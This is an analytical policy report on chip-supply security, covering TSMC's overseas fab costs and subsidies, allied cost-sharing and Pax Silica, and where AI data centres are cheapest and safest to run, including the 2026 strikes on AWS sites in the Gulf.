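| TechInsights, 2025 | Processing a wafer | Under 10% |
| Miao, 2024 | Chipmaking capacity, in a calibrated model | 7.5% |

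Much of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $20 billion, of which $18 billion is for machines and $2 billion for the building. The machines cost the same everywhere. If the building costs four times as much in Arizona, an investor must spend $26 billion on the fab there, or 30 per cent more. But an accountant working out the cost of a wafer spreads the cost of the machines over about five years and that of the building over perhaps twenty. The yearly charge is then $3.7 billion in Taiwan and $4 billion in Arizona, a gap of only 8 per cent.

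Huang blamed the construction gap on labour, permits, safety rules, inflation and inexperience. In January 2025 Wei said building a fab in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and that TSMC had spent $35 million helping to write some 18,000 rules because none existed for such a plant. Some of this delay and expense came from going first, so later fabs should avoid it.

Running costs add less than people often assume, since Miao found that staff account for only about 2 per cent of the operating costs of a modern production line. Supplies matter more. Wei said that some chemicals cost five times as much in the United States, and that TSMC found it cheaper to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Arizona. Chang's estimate of 50 per cent may be so much higher than the recent ones because it drew on decades of running a small American plant with no cluster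 of suppliers around it.

BCG and Kim disagree about how much of the gap is due to foreign subsidies. BCG attributed 40 to 70 per cent of it to more generous incentives abroad. Kim calls it a misconception that Taiwan and South Korea subsidise their fabs heavily, and thinks their real advantage is a stable business environment with fewer permits and more predictable rules. If Kim is right, permit reform could close part of the gap at little public expense, whereas BCG's explanation implies that the United States has to keep paying subsidies. The construction figures seem to support Kim, since foreign subsidies cannot explain why the same building costs four times as much in Arizona.

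### What TSMC's profits show

TSMC does not publish the cost of an Arizona wafer, but it expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points in the next few years and by 3 to 4 later. That margin was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's 2026 revenue should be about $176 billion, so a reduction of 2 to 3 points would cost it $3.5–5.3 billion a year.

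This implies a much bigger cost gap than the wafer estimates do. If the overseas fabs bring in a tenth of TSMC's revenue, a loss of 2 to 3 margin points across the company means $20 to $30 of extra cost on every $100 of overseas sales. Chips that sell for $100 and cost about $30 to make in Taiwan would cost $50 to $60 to make abroad.

The lasting gap is probably smaller, because some of the overseas fabs already have staff but few or no chips to sell, and the Japanese fab makes older chips that would earn lower margins wherever TSMC made them. Results have also sometimes beaten forecasts. According to Stock Alarm (2025), TSMC had expected to lose 2 to 3 percentage points of margin in 2025 but later lowered that estimate to 1 to 2 because of its larger overall scale.

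TSMC's quarterly profits in Arizona are an even rougher guide. Taiwan News reported that they fell by 99 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million (about $1.3 million). But TSMC was preparing a second fab at the time, and a subsidiary's profit depends partly on what its parent company pays it. It may be more surprising that the first fab made a substantial profit within its first year.

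TSMC's margins also leave out part of the cost, because subsidies reduce the recorded price of its buildings and machines. If the tax credit is worth $70 billion over ten years, it adds $7 billion a year to the roughly $5 billion that TSMC bears itself. At a 1 per cent yearly chance of war, a programme costing $12 billion a year has to prevent $1.2 trillion of losses to break even, about a fifth of the $5.9 trillion that a blockade might cost the world. A single plant cannot prevent that much, but twelve might if they could run without Taiwan.

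### What an Arizona wafer still needs

A finished wafer must be packaged before its chips can be used. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but it still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, and the American company Amkor is building one nearby that should open in 2028. Until such plants open, a blockade of Taiwan could stop Arizona's wafers from becoming accelerators, unless Intel or another company could package them. Packaging is already scarce. Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing method.

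Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana, but it will package memory chips rather than make them. Kim worries less about memory than about processors, because three companies make it to a common standard and most of it comes from allies. A customer can replace one company's memory with another's fairly easily, whereas a processor designed for TSMC cannot simply move to Samsung. That reasoning is weaker in a severe shortage, when the other two companies have no memory to spare.

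The CHIPS Act did little for chemicals and other materials. Their makers didn't qualify for the tax credit, so the programme would have had to cover about 40 per cent of their costs instead of adding 5 to 15 per cent on top of the credit. Officials hoped suppliers would follow the big fabs, but Taiwanese suppliers told Kim to come back when there was a third fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan. Taiwan is now raising at least $4 billion for an industrial park in Texas that would house small suppliers to companies such as TSMC and Foxconn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*. If the park succeeds, it could fill a gap the American programme left, though many of the firms would still have their owners and main plants in Taiwan.

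Engineers are harder to replace than supplies such as acid. In 2024 about half of TSMC's 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. TSMC also develops new processes in its laboratories in Taiwan, and says it now takes five to seven years to develop a generation such as A14 and bring it to full production. An Arizona fab cut off from Taiwan could keep making its existing chips but would have trouble moving to the next generation. American immigration policy can make this dependence worse. Kim recalls that when Koreans reacted to pictures of shackled Korean workers in Georgia, one commentator said the United States seemed to want Korea's money and technology but not its people.

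The Arizona plants could still be useful in a crisis. Kim suggests measuring security by the time it takes to recover from a disruption. Qualifying a chip at a new fab takes two to three years after the fab is built. A company that has already qualified its chip in Arizona would need more capacity but could skip both steps, even if it buys most of its supply from Taiwan. On this measure, a fab that can make many kinds of chip may be worth more than one that makes a large number of a single kind. Kim says officials debated whether a line for older 28-nanometre chips would do more for resilience than another 3-nanometre fab.

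### Japan and Europe

TSMC built its first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, faster than its first in Arizona. Construction in Kumamoto began in 2022, about a year after Arizona, yet both fabs started volume production at the end of 2024. Japan offered up to ¥476 billion, more than a third of the cost, and Sony, which wanted the chips for its cameras, was a part-owner. The Kumamoto fab makes older chips, which are easier to produce, so the comparison slightly overstates Japan's advantage. But it is consistent with Kim's view that predictable rules and nearby suppliers matter as much as money. TSMC has since upgraded its plans for a second Kumamoto fab, which should make 3-nanometre chips from 2028.

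Japan is also backing a much riskier venture. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with support from Toyota, Sony and others, is trying to make 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. By July 2025, when it produced working test transistors, the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, over three times its offer for the first Kumamoto fab. Rapidus aimed to start volume production in 2027. Miao found that foundries almost always move up one generation at a time, but Rapidus is trying to start at the frontier. It looks unlikely to succeed, but it could give Japan a leading-edge producer that doesn't depend on Taiwan, which Kumamoto never will.

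The European Union set a target of making 20 per cent of the world's chips, by value, by 2030. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, concluded in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to meet it. The European Commission's own forecast was 11.7 per cent, up from 9.8 per cent in 2022. The auditors also noted that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the €86 billion that the EU's chip plan was expected to mobilise. Most of the rest had to come from national governments and companies, so the Commission had little power to meet the target it had set.

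That forecast dates from July 2024 and may have been too high. Two months later Intel postponed two fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, worth €30 billion, and in July 2025 it cancelled them. Intel was losing money and did not have enough customers to fill the fabs. Germany had offered €9.9 billion in aid, about a third of the cost. It had not paid out the aid when Intel cancelled, but it had lost several years.

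A smaller German project has gone better. TSMC and three European chip companies are building a €10 billion fab in Dresden with €5 billion of public aid. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) confirms that construction has started. The fab will make chips for cars and industrial equipment. These won't add to Europe's supply of AI accelerators, but they could be very useful in a dispute like the one over Nexperia's car chips.

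### What would companies have built anyway?

A subsidy improves security only if it leads companies to build plants they would not otherwise have built. Suppose companies invest $100 billion and receive a 35 per cent tax credit, which costs the government $35 billion. If they would have invested nothing without the credit, each extra dollar of investment costs taxpayers 35 cents. If they would have invested $60 billion anyway, the credit adds only $40 billion of investment, and each extra dollar costs taxpayers about 88 cents.

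TSMC was already expecting government support when it announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act, so the early announcement doesn't show that it needed no subsidy. According to the statement on SemiWiki, TSMC bases its overseas decisions on customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support". A company has an incentive to call its subsidies necessary, but the claim is plausible for the first fab because American construction costs are so high.

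It is less convincing for the later ones. TSMC attributed its July 2026 expansion to strong demand from American customers, while the U.S. Department of Commerce presented it as a result of the January trade deal with Taiwan. Neither mentioned a new grant. But the new plants may qualify for the tax credit, and wider tariffs remained a threat, so the expansion does not prove that TSMC would have built them without government pressure or money.

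Magdeburg and Kumamoto are a cleaner comparison because both governments offered to cover around a third of the cost or somewhat more. TSMC had Sony as a committed customer and built its fab in Kumamoto. Intel, which lacked customers, did not build in Magdeburg. Two projects are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a subsidy can influence which country a company builds in but cannot make up for missing orders. Wei made a similar point about TSMC's state-backed rivals, saying that public money is "nice to have" but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust decide who wins.

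The clearest waste comes from raising the tax credit from 25 to 35 per cent, because the higher rate also goes to plants that companies had begun years earlier. TSMC committed to its second Arizona fab in 2022 and finished the building before it started moving in the machines, which now appear to qualify for the higher rate. On $20 billion of machines, the extra ten points would be worth $2 billion. That money may help pay for later plants, but TSMC had already decided to build this one without it.

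## When should a country rely on allies instead of building at home?

Besides building at home, a country can protect itself against losing Taiwan's chips by buying from several foreign suppliers or by moving production into allied or trusted countries, which economists call friend-shoring. According to Bruegel's *How to de-risk*, the standard advice to the European Union is to identify the products for which it depends on too few suppliers, find more of them, and otherwise keep trade as open as possible. Relying on foreign suppliers usually costs less than making everything at home, but it offers little protection if one event could stop all of them or if an ally keeps its chips for itself.

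### Suppliers that fail together

Suppose each of two foreign suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If instead 4 of those 5 percentage points come from a regional war that would close both suppliers, the chance that both fail is about 4 per cent.

| Source of chips | Chance of getting none in a given year |
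|---|---|
| One foreign supplier | 5% |
| Two foreign suppliers with unrelated risks | 0.25% |
| Two foreign suppliers that share a 4% risk of war | About 4% |
| One home factory with a 1% risk of fire or earthquake | 1% |

Relying on two allied suppliers is safer than relying on the home factory if their risks are unrelated, but four times as risky if both are in the same war zone. South Korea and Japan therefore offer little protection against a war over Taiwan, since both depend on ports near the fighting. A fab in Dresden would protect better against that war than a Korean fab that was equally reliable in normal times.

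### When firms diversify too little or too much

Companies have their own reasons to find a second supplier, so a government needs to know whether they already do enough. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) models how firms choose their suppliers. Each firm makes its own product and cannot produce it without one critical input, which a supplier has to customise. Inputs are cheaper abroad, but supply is safer at home. A firm can have a supplier at home, one abroad or one in each place, and pays a fixed cost to set up each relationship. A strike or fire may then stop a single supplier, while an epidemic or political conflict may stop every supplier in a country.

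A firm with a backup supplier can keep selling when its rivals cannot. That helps its customers, but some of its profit comes at its rivals' expense. If a firm's main supplier fails one year in ten, and a backup would let the firm earn $80 in such a year, the backup is worth $8 a year to the firm.

- If customers would gain $40 beyond what they pay and rivals would lose $60, the country gains $60 in a bad year (80 + 40 – 60), or $6 a year on average. The firm would pay $7 for a backup that is worth only $6 to the country.
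- If rivals would lose only $10, the country gains $110 in a bad year, or $11 a year on average. The firm would refuse to pay $9 for a backup that is worth $11 to the country.

Whether the gain to customers outweighs the loss to rivals depends on how buyers respond to prices. In the form of demand that trade economists use most, the two cancel out. But firms also charge more than their costs, so people buy too little. Backup suppliers help by keeping more products on sale, so in this case the government should subsidise having two suppliers, without favouring home or foreign ones.

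For many consumer goods, however, buyers become more sensitive to price as the price rises. The losses to rivals then outweigh the gains to customers, and firms may diversify too much. When Grossman and colleagues assume that home and foreign suppliers are equally cheap and safe, the best policy is a tax on keeping backup suppliers if higher prices reduce total purchases only a little, and a subsidy if purchases fall a lot.

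This is a useful warning against subsidising every company that wants a second supplier, but it is a weaker objection to subsidising chips. The model counts rivals' losses in full because it assumes that households in the home country own all the firms, whereas a real government would care less about foreign carmakers' profits. The model also leaves out laid-off workers and a government's bargaining power. It includes only one foreign country, so it cannot be used to compare two allies in the same war zone with two that are far apart.

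A government generally needs one policy to influence how many suppliers firms have and another to influence where those suppliers are. The second policy may favour either domestic or foreign suppliers. If foreign suppliers are riskier and no cheaper, most firms buy at home, so a domestic disaster leaves few products on sale, at high prices. The best policy can then be to encourage buying abroad. If foreign suppliers are much cheaper and equally safe, the best policy can be to encourage buying at home. The United States experienced the risk of buying mostly at home in 2022, when it made nearly all its own baby formula. The closure of one factory in Michigan helped to empty shelves across the country, and the government flew in formula from Europe.

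### Paying an ally to build

Kooi proposes an "economic security union", in which a country pays allies to produce goods outside their comparative advantage so that the paying country can better withstand a trade cut-off. The payments should go to industries where an ally has an advantage over the home country but does not specialise, because it is even better at something else. In the invented example below, the ally's costs include what its workers and machines could have earned in other industries.

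| Product | Cost from an exposed supplier | Cost in the ally | Cost at home | Cheapest protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip packaging | $100 | $110 | $130 | Pay the ally $10 |
| Chemicals | $100 | $90 | $130 | None needed, as the ally already makes them |
| Server assembly | $100 | $120 | $105 | Pay a home producer $5 |

In late 2024 Kooi still listed the theory of this union as work in progress. It needs to account for the chance that an ally won't deliver. In the heat-pump example, a completely reliable alternative was worth $40 per chip to the country (5 per cent of $800). In the packaging row, using the ally costs $20 less than building at home. The ally is therefore the better choice if its chance of failing to deliver in a crisis is below 50 per cent ($20 ÷ $40).

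If a missing chip would cost the country $4,000, a reliable alternative is worth $200, and relying on the ally makes sense only if its chance of failing is below 10 per cent ($20 ÷ $200). A country can therefore depend on a fairly unreliable ally for the chips in its heat pumps, but not for those in its air defences.

### Buying from an ally before a crisis

Ordinary purchases can also lead an ally to build more capacity. In Kooi's example, the United States expects to lose Taiwanese chips in a conflict and to buy more from South Korea instead. If it buys more Korean chips in peacetime, Korean companies have a reason to build more fabs. Those fabs will be available when the conflict starts, whereas orders placed after that will mostly raise the price.

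Suppose the United States would buy 20 million Korean chips in a conflict, and the extra fabs would lower their price from $200 to $180. The United States would save $400 million. Kooi multiplies this saving by the adversary's bargaining strength, θ, so if θ is 0.1, the United States should be willing to spend up to $40 million to encourage the extra purchases. In line with the targeting principle, Kooi considers paying the ally directly more efficient than encouraging purchases.

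The buyer has to be large enough to affect how much its ally builds. Even then, Kooi's model probably overstates the benefit, because the allies in it trade only with the home country. In a real crisis, Japanese and European companies would bid for the same Korean chips.

Kooi also recommends investing in the ability to change suppliers. A pipeline from Russia can bring Germany only Russian gas, while a terminal for liquefied gas can receive gas from many countries. The terminal deserves a larger subsidy, but only if Germany would switch suppliers in a conflict. Qualifying a chip for production in both Arizona and Taiwan is a similar investment.

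### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, an American initiative covering minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure, is the broadest attempt to organise allied supply. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven countries that signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* reports that Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement but is not a formal signatory.

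Membership probably grew so fast because joining commits a country to very little. Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026) describes the declaration as non-binding. Its signatories promise to coordinate export controls, funding and technology screening, but they have no treaty obligations. CEPA's *Pax Silica* says the membership criteria are unclear and the commitments vague.

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions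 (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments have the most direct authority over TSMC and ASML, did not sign it.

Pax Silica has little money behind it so far. In March the US State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The whole sum would be less than 4 per cent of TSMC's $6.6 billion grant for Arizona. In August the department offered up to $50 million for a system to check cargo, starting in Panama, which would help to track chips but not to make them. By mid-November there was no confirmed award.

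### Laws and funded projects

Allied governments have gone further in restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of these machines but did not publish the terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and new Dutch rules followed in September. The United States needed partners because China could otherwise have replaced some American machines with Japanese ones. These controls are legally binding on companies, unlike anything in Pax Silica, but they don't increase the allies' own supply of chips.

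The agreement also came after American pressure, so it isn't a pure example of cooperation. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its bargaining power, even though ASML is based there.

The EU's next attempt at such a policy is the Chips Act 2.0, which aims to make chip supply more resilient. The European Commission adopted it as a proposal shortly before signing the Pax Silica declaration. The European Parliament and national governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law. One test will be whether the Commission controls more of the money than it did under the first chip plan. It will also be difficult to decide what is worth paying for. Bown (2024) reviewed the EU's earlier economic-security measures and avoided making recommendations, partly because there are no reasonable estimates of many of their costs and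 benefits.

| Arrangement | What governments have promised or required | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Non-binding coordination | 25 signatories by August 2026 |
| San Francisco Declaration | Five working groups | Ten signatories |
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million from the United States | No confirmed spending |
| Chip equipment controls | Export licences | In force in all three countries |
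| EU Chips Act 2.0 | More resilient chip supply | Proposal |
| TSMC's first Kumamoto fab | Up to ¥476 billion from Japan | In production |
| TSMC's Dresden fab | €5 billion of public aid | Under construction |

Of the arrangements in the table, only the two fabs add chipmaking capacity, and neither came from Pax Silica. In both cases a government wanted a fab on its own territory and paid a company to build it. Other allies may benefit, but they did not share the cost.

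### Free-riding and subsidy races

When one ally builds a fab, the others get some protection without paying for it, so each may wait for another to build. But governments also want the jobs and control that come with a fab at home, which can lead them to outbid one another for new fabs.

Suppose a company will build a fab in one of two allied countries if it receives a $3 billion subsidy. The result depends on how much more each government values a fab at home than one in the other country.

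| | Both want to host | Each prefers the other to host |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from a fab at home | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| Benefit from a fab in the other country | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Gain from hosting, after a $3 billion subsidy | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Likely result | Bids rise to $5 billion | Each waits for the other |

In the first case, both governments keep bidding until the subsidy reaches $5 billion, when each would gain as much from letting the other country host the fab as from hosting it. Each then gains $4 billion, and the company gets $2 billion more than it needed. If the governments had agreed to offer only $3 billion, the host could have paid the other country $1 billion, and each would have gained $5 billion.

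In the second case, the government that hosts the fab gains $3 billion, while the other gains $4 billion without paying anything. If the other government paid the host $500 million, each would gain $3.5 billion. This is a small version of Kooi's economic security union. Cost-sharing therefore helps with both problems, although the money flows in opposite directions.

Sharing costs is easier if a group can exclude countries that do not pay. A reserve of chips for contributors is what economists call a club good, because members share it but outsiders cannot use it. The lower world prices that result from a new fab, however, benefit everyone. The European Policy Centre wants such clubs to set explicit rules on membership, cost-sharing and effects on the wider market. It recommends common funding instead of separate national schemes for benefits that all Europeans share.

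### Allies with leverage of their own

An ally that controls an important input can restrict its supply during a dispute, just as an adversary can. In July 2019, during a quarrel over forced labour in the Second World War, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Both countries were American allies and later became founding signatories of Pax Silica. Japan restored normal treatment in 2023. The dispute did not stop Korean chip production, but it gave Korean companies good reason to look for other suppliers.

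An ally may also put its own buyers first without hostile intent. Under the EU's 2023 Chips Act, the Commission can require some subsidised fabs to prioritise orders for critical sectors during a declared crisis. That makes sense for European taxpayers, but an American carmaker that relied on a fab in Dresden might have to wait.

Since 2025, allies have had more reason to doubt the United States. Kucik and Gray (2025), in *America’s Allies are Essential to Economic Security*, argue that American trade policy has overcorrected and that the United States must win its allies back. CEPA says the "America First" ideology does little to reassure potential partners. The chip tariffs have probably added to this doubt. Ruhl expects redirecting supply chains and relocating production to take decades, so an ally considering a new fab for American customers has to consider the policies of several future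 presidents.

Signing a declaration does not guarantee supplies. In November 2026 Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Singapore and three neighbouring countries while it worked out how to comply with new American export rules, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). The rules were dated 16 November, the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. They targeted Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, not Singapore, and the halt may be temporary, but Singapore's buyers still lost access to new servers.

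Doubts like these push allies to make more at home, and Clayton and colleagues' theory suggests that countries acting alone already tend to go too far in that direction. The United States cannot safely ignore its allies' interests either, since its fabs need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. This mutual dependence gives each ally a reason to keep supplying the others, and that reason would weaken if one of them brought every step home.

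### Making promises easier to trust

Shared stockpiles are the simplest remedy for goods that can be stored for a long time. Members of the International Energy Agency that are net oil importers must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and members can release oil together in an emergency. Silicon Continent points out that reserves protect against coercion without dismantling open trade. Allies could stockpile gallium or rare earths in the same way, and agree in advance how much each could draw. A country that keeps its share on its own territory does not have to trust anyone to ship it in a crisis. Stockpiling would also work for the chips in cars and hospital equipment, but less well for AI accelerators.

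Purchase guarantees suit goods that need continuous production. Doolpa reports that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wants Pax Silica's members to commit to buying from allied fabs, invest jointly and match their export controls. Governments could promise to buy a set number of wafers each year for ten years if private customers did not. That would address the lack of customers that helped end Intel's project in Magdeburg. In return, the governments could ask for a fixed share of output during a shortage. The host government could still override the contract, so this works best where the host also depends on the buyers for something important.

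Subsidy limits would help prevent bidding races, but they are hard to design. Governments don't know the smallest subsidy a company would accept, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate it. In December 2022 the United States and the EU agreed to exchange information about their chip subsidies, which makes it harder for a company to use one's offer to bid up the other's. A cap would also have to cover tax breaks, cheap land and discounted electricity, and the United States would have to accept limits on its own tax credit.

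## Where is it cheapest to train AI, and how do security risks change the answer?

A country that has secured its supply of chips still has to decide where to run them. A company can train a model in any country that has enough electricity and allows the chips in, then send it home in hours. Advanced chips are cheapest to make in Taiwan, which China claims, but American companies can train AI at home almost as profitably as anywhere in the world. The harder questions are what to do when American sites run short of power, and what countries with few data centres should do.

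### What a data centre costs

Developers describe the size of a data centre by the electrical power it needs. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), models a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. The model adds up twelve years of revenue and costs, includes the site's value at the end, and converts everything to today's money. The total for the United States is about $10 billion.

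About 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost goes on chips and other IT equipment, which cost much the same everywhere. A country that could supply everything else for a quarter less would save only 5 per cent of that capital cost. Cheap land and low wages therefore do very little to reduce a data centre's costs, much as Miao found for fabs. Electricity also matters less than people tend to assume, since it costs less than 5 per cent of revenue in the model.

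Time to power, the time from a data centre's approval until its chips are running, matters more than the price of electricity. A one-year delay costs more than paying twice as much for power.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
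| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

The first figure is roughly the cost of receiving the money late. The model discounts future income by about 6 per cent a year, so $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today, a loss of $570 million. A company that trains its own models may lose much more, because its rivals spend the year improving theirs.

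Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time to power at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The US figure is an average of about 18 months for developers who install their own gas turbines and about 30 for those who wait for a grid connection.

The UAE ranks first, about 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States, and Finland, Canada and India come next. Carnegie's researchers attribute the UAE's lead largely to construction speed, but their own figures suggest that speed accounts for only part of it. The United States is only two months slower, but it would have to build nine months faster to overtake the UAE, so taxes and other costs presumably explain most of the gap.

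None of these gaps is large. A 5 per cent rise in revenue would add 8.5 per cent to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's lead. The estimates of building times outside the United States are also rough, because they rely on a handful of projects in each country.

A bigger limitation is that 100 MW is no longer enough to train a leading model. The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, had more than 200 MW of AI computing capacity by December 2025, and the UAE plans a 5 GW campus. Running all year, a 5 GW campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity, which is 1 per cent of US generation but over 5 per cent of the Gulf states' combined generation. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, compares the campus's needs with a quarter of the UAE's current demand. It is also hard to power sites of this size with on-site turbines, which give American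 developers much of their speed. The ranking may therefore differ for frontier training, where the main question is who can supply enough power.

### Who has the compute now

So far, most AI chips have gone to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These estimates are based on customs records and include the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count of large chip clusters gave similar shares for May 2025, about three-quarters for the United States and 15 per cent for China. The European Union has less than 5 per cent.

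The 72 and 10 per cent shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of nearly 5,300 by country. Americans have less reason to worry about this concentration than about concentration in chipmaking, because this one is in their own country. For other countries, the United States is the supplier that could cut them off. Ownership is concentrated too, with five American companies holding an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

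### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* reports further damage to AWS's Bahrain operation in April.

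AWS groups its data centres into zones that back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut. The UAE had three zones, and the strikes knocked out two of them at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports outages at three large Emirati banks and at Careem, an app for taxis and food delivery. AWS had planned for separate accidents, but the two zones failed together because they were in the same war zone. Two allied chip suppliers might fail together for the same reason.

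AWS told customers to move their work to Europe, Asia or the United States. Some government agencies, banks and hospitals could not do so because data-residency rules required them to keep their data in the country. These rules, which are meant to give a country more control over its data, prolonged the outages. Estonia has a better arrangement. It keeps copies of important government data in a "data embassy", on servers abroad that remain under Estonian law.

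RUSI thinks Iran deliberately targeted the data centres to deter foreign investors in the Gulf and disrupt daily life. An Iranian news agency said Iran hit the Bahrain site to learn how such centres supported its enemies' military. The American armed forces use AWS, though Iran probably did not know whether these sites did any military work. Cloud companies don't disclose which customers use which buildings, so a civilian customer such as a bank cannot tell whether it shares one with a legitimate military target, and neither can an attacker.

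Data centres are also hard to protect from air attack. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explains that their fences and cameras are there to stop intruders, while cooling units and generators stand in the open. An attacker who destroys enough cooling units can shut down the site without damaging any chips.

### What the war did to the UAE's lead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for $100 million of cover after fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. Their ranking doesn't account for the war, but they also calculate how it might affect a project in the UAE.

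| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding IT | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged war scenario, the UAE drops from first place to sixth, even with insurance at a fifth of the price quoted after the outbreak. A 100 MW site costs perhaps $4 billion to build. Insuring all of it at 5 per cent a year would cost $200 million annually, or about $1.7 billion in today's money over twelve years, which is a sixth of the site's value. Prices from the start of a war probably won't last that long, and a Gulf government could bear some of the risk itself. But if those prices did last, the insurance alone would cost far more than the UAE's original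 advantage was worth.

The Gulf's air defences performed well. By 6 May, Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 253 had got through, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), which concludes that defending AI data centres is feasible. But a single huge campus would still be vulnerable to a concentrated attack. If each drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 50 at one site has a better than 90 per cent chance of landing at least one.

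The UAE seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the country is replacing its planned ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Smaller sites work well for answering users' questions, which each site can do by itself, but less well for frontier training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

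### Stealing the model

A thief who copies a trained model gets the result of the training without paying for it. The owner still has the model, so the theft may go unnoticed. The risk depends partly on the site, because local staff and officials may be able to enter the building or demand access to its systems. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about the Gulf states' close ties to the Chinese government.

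A developer has good reasons to guard its model, but it ignores part of the harm a theft would do. Imagine that a stolen model would cost the developer $500 million in sales and cost the rest of its country another $2 billion, mainly by helping an adversary catch up. Training at home would cost $50 million more and reduce the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. That protection is worth $25 million to the developer and $125 million to the country as a whole, so the developer trains abroad even though the country would be better off if it trained at home. The heat-pump manufacturer has the same problem with chips.

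For a while, the US government planned to control where developers sent their AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. The rule added export controls on the unpublished weights (the numbers that make up a model) of certain advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

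A licence requirement does not prevent theft, but it would have given the government a say in where developers kept valuable models. Such a rule would need to cover where models are run as well as where they are trained, because a developer that trains a model in Texas and runs it for customers on servers in Abu Dhabi has a copy in both places.

### What the host government can do

Once a company has installed its chips in a data center, the host government can raise the company's taxes, demand a local partner or seize the site. In countries with state-owned utilities, it can also turn off the power. The UAE builds quickly partly because officials can tell utilities to put AI projects first, and the same officials could presumably tell utilities to disconnect a project.

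Phillips-Robins and colleagues see this influence as a reason to host data centres, because a government can negotiate more easily with a company that has sunk money into its territory. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real damage by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can. This is McLaren's argument about sunk costs from the host's point of view. A host can demand more from a company that has invested more before the company would prefer to leave.

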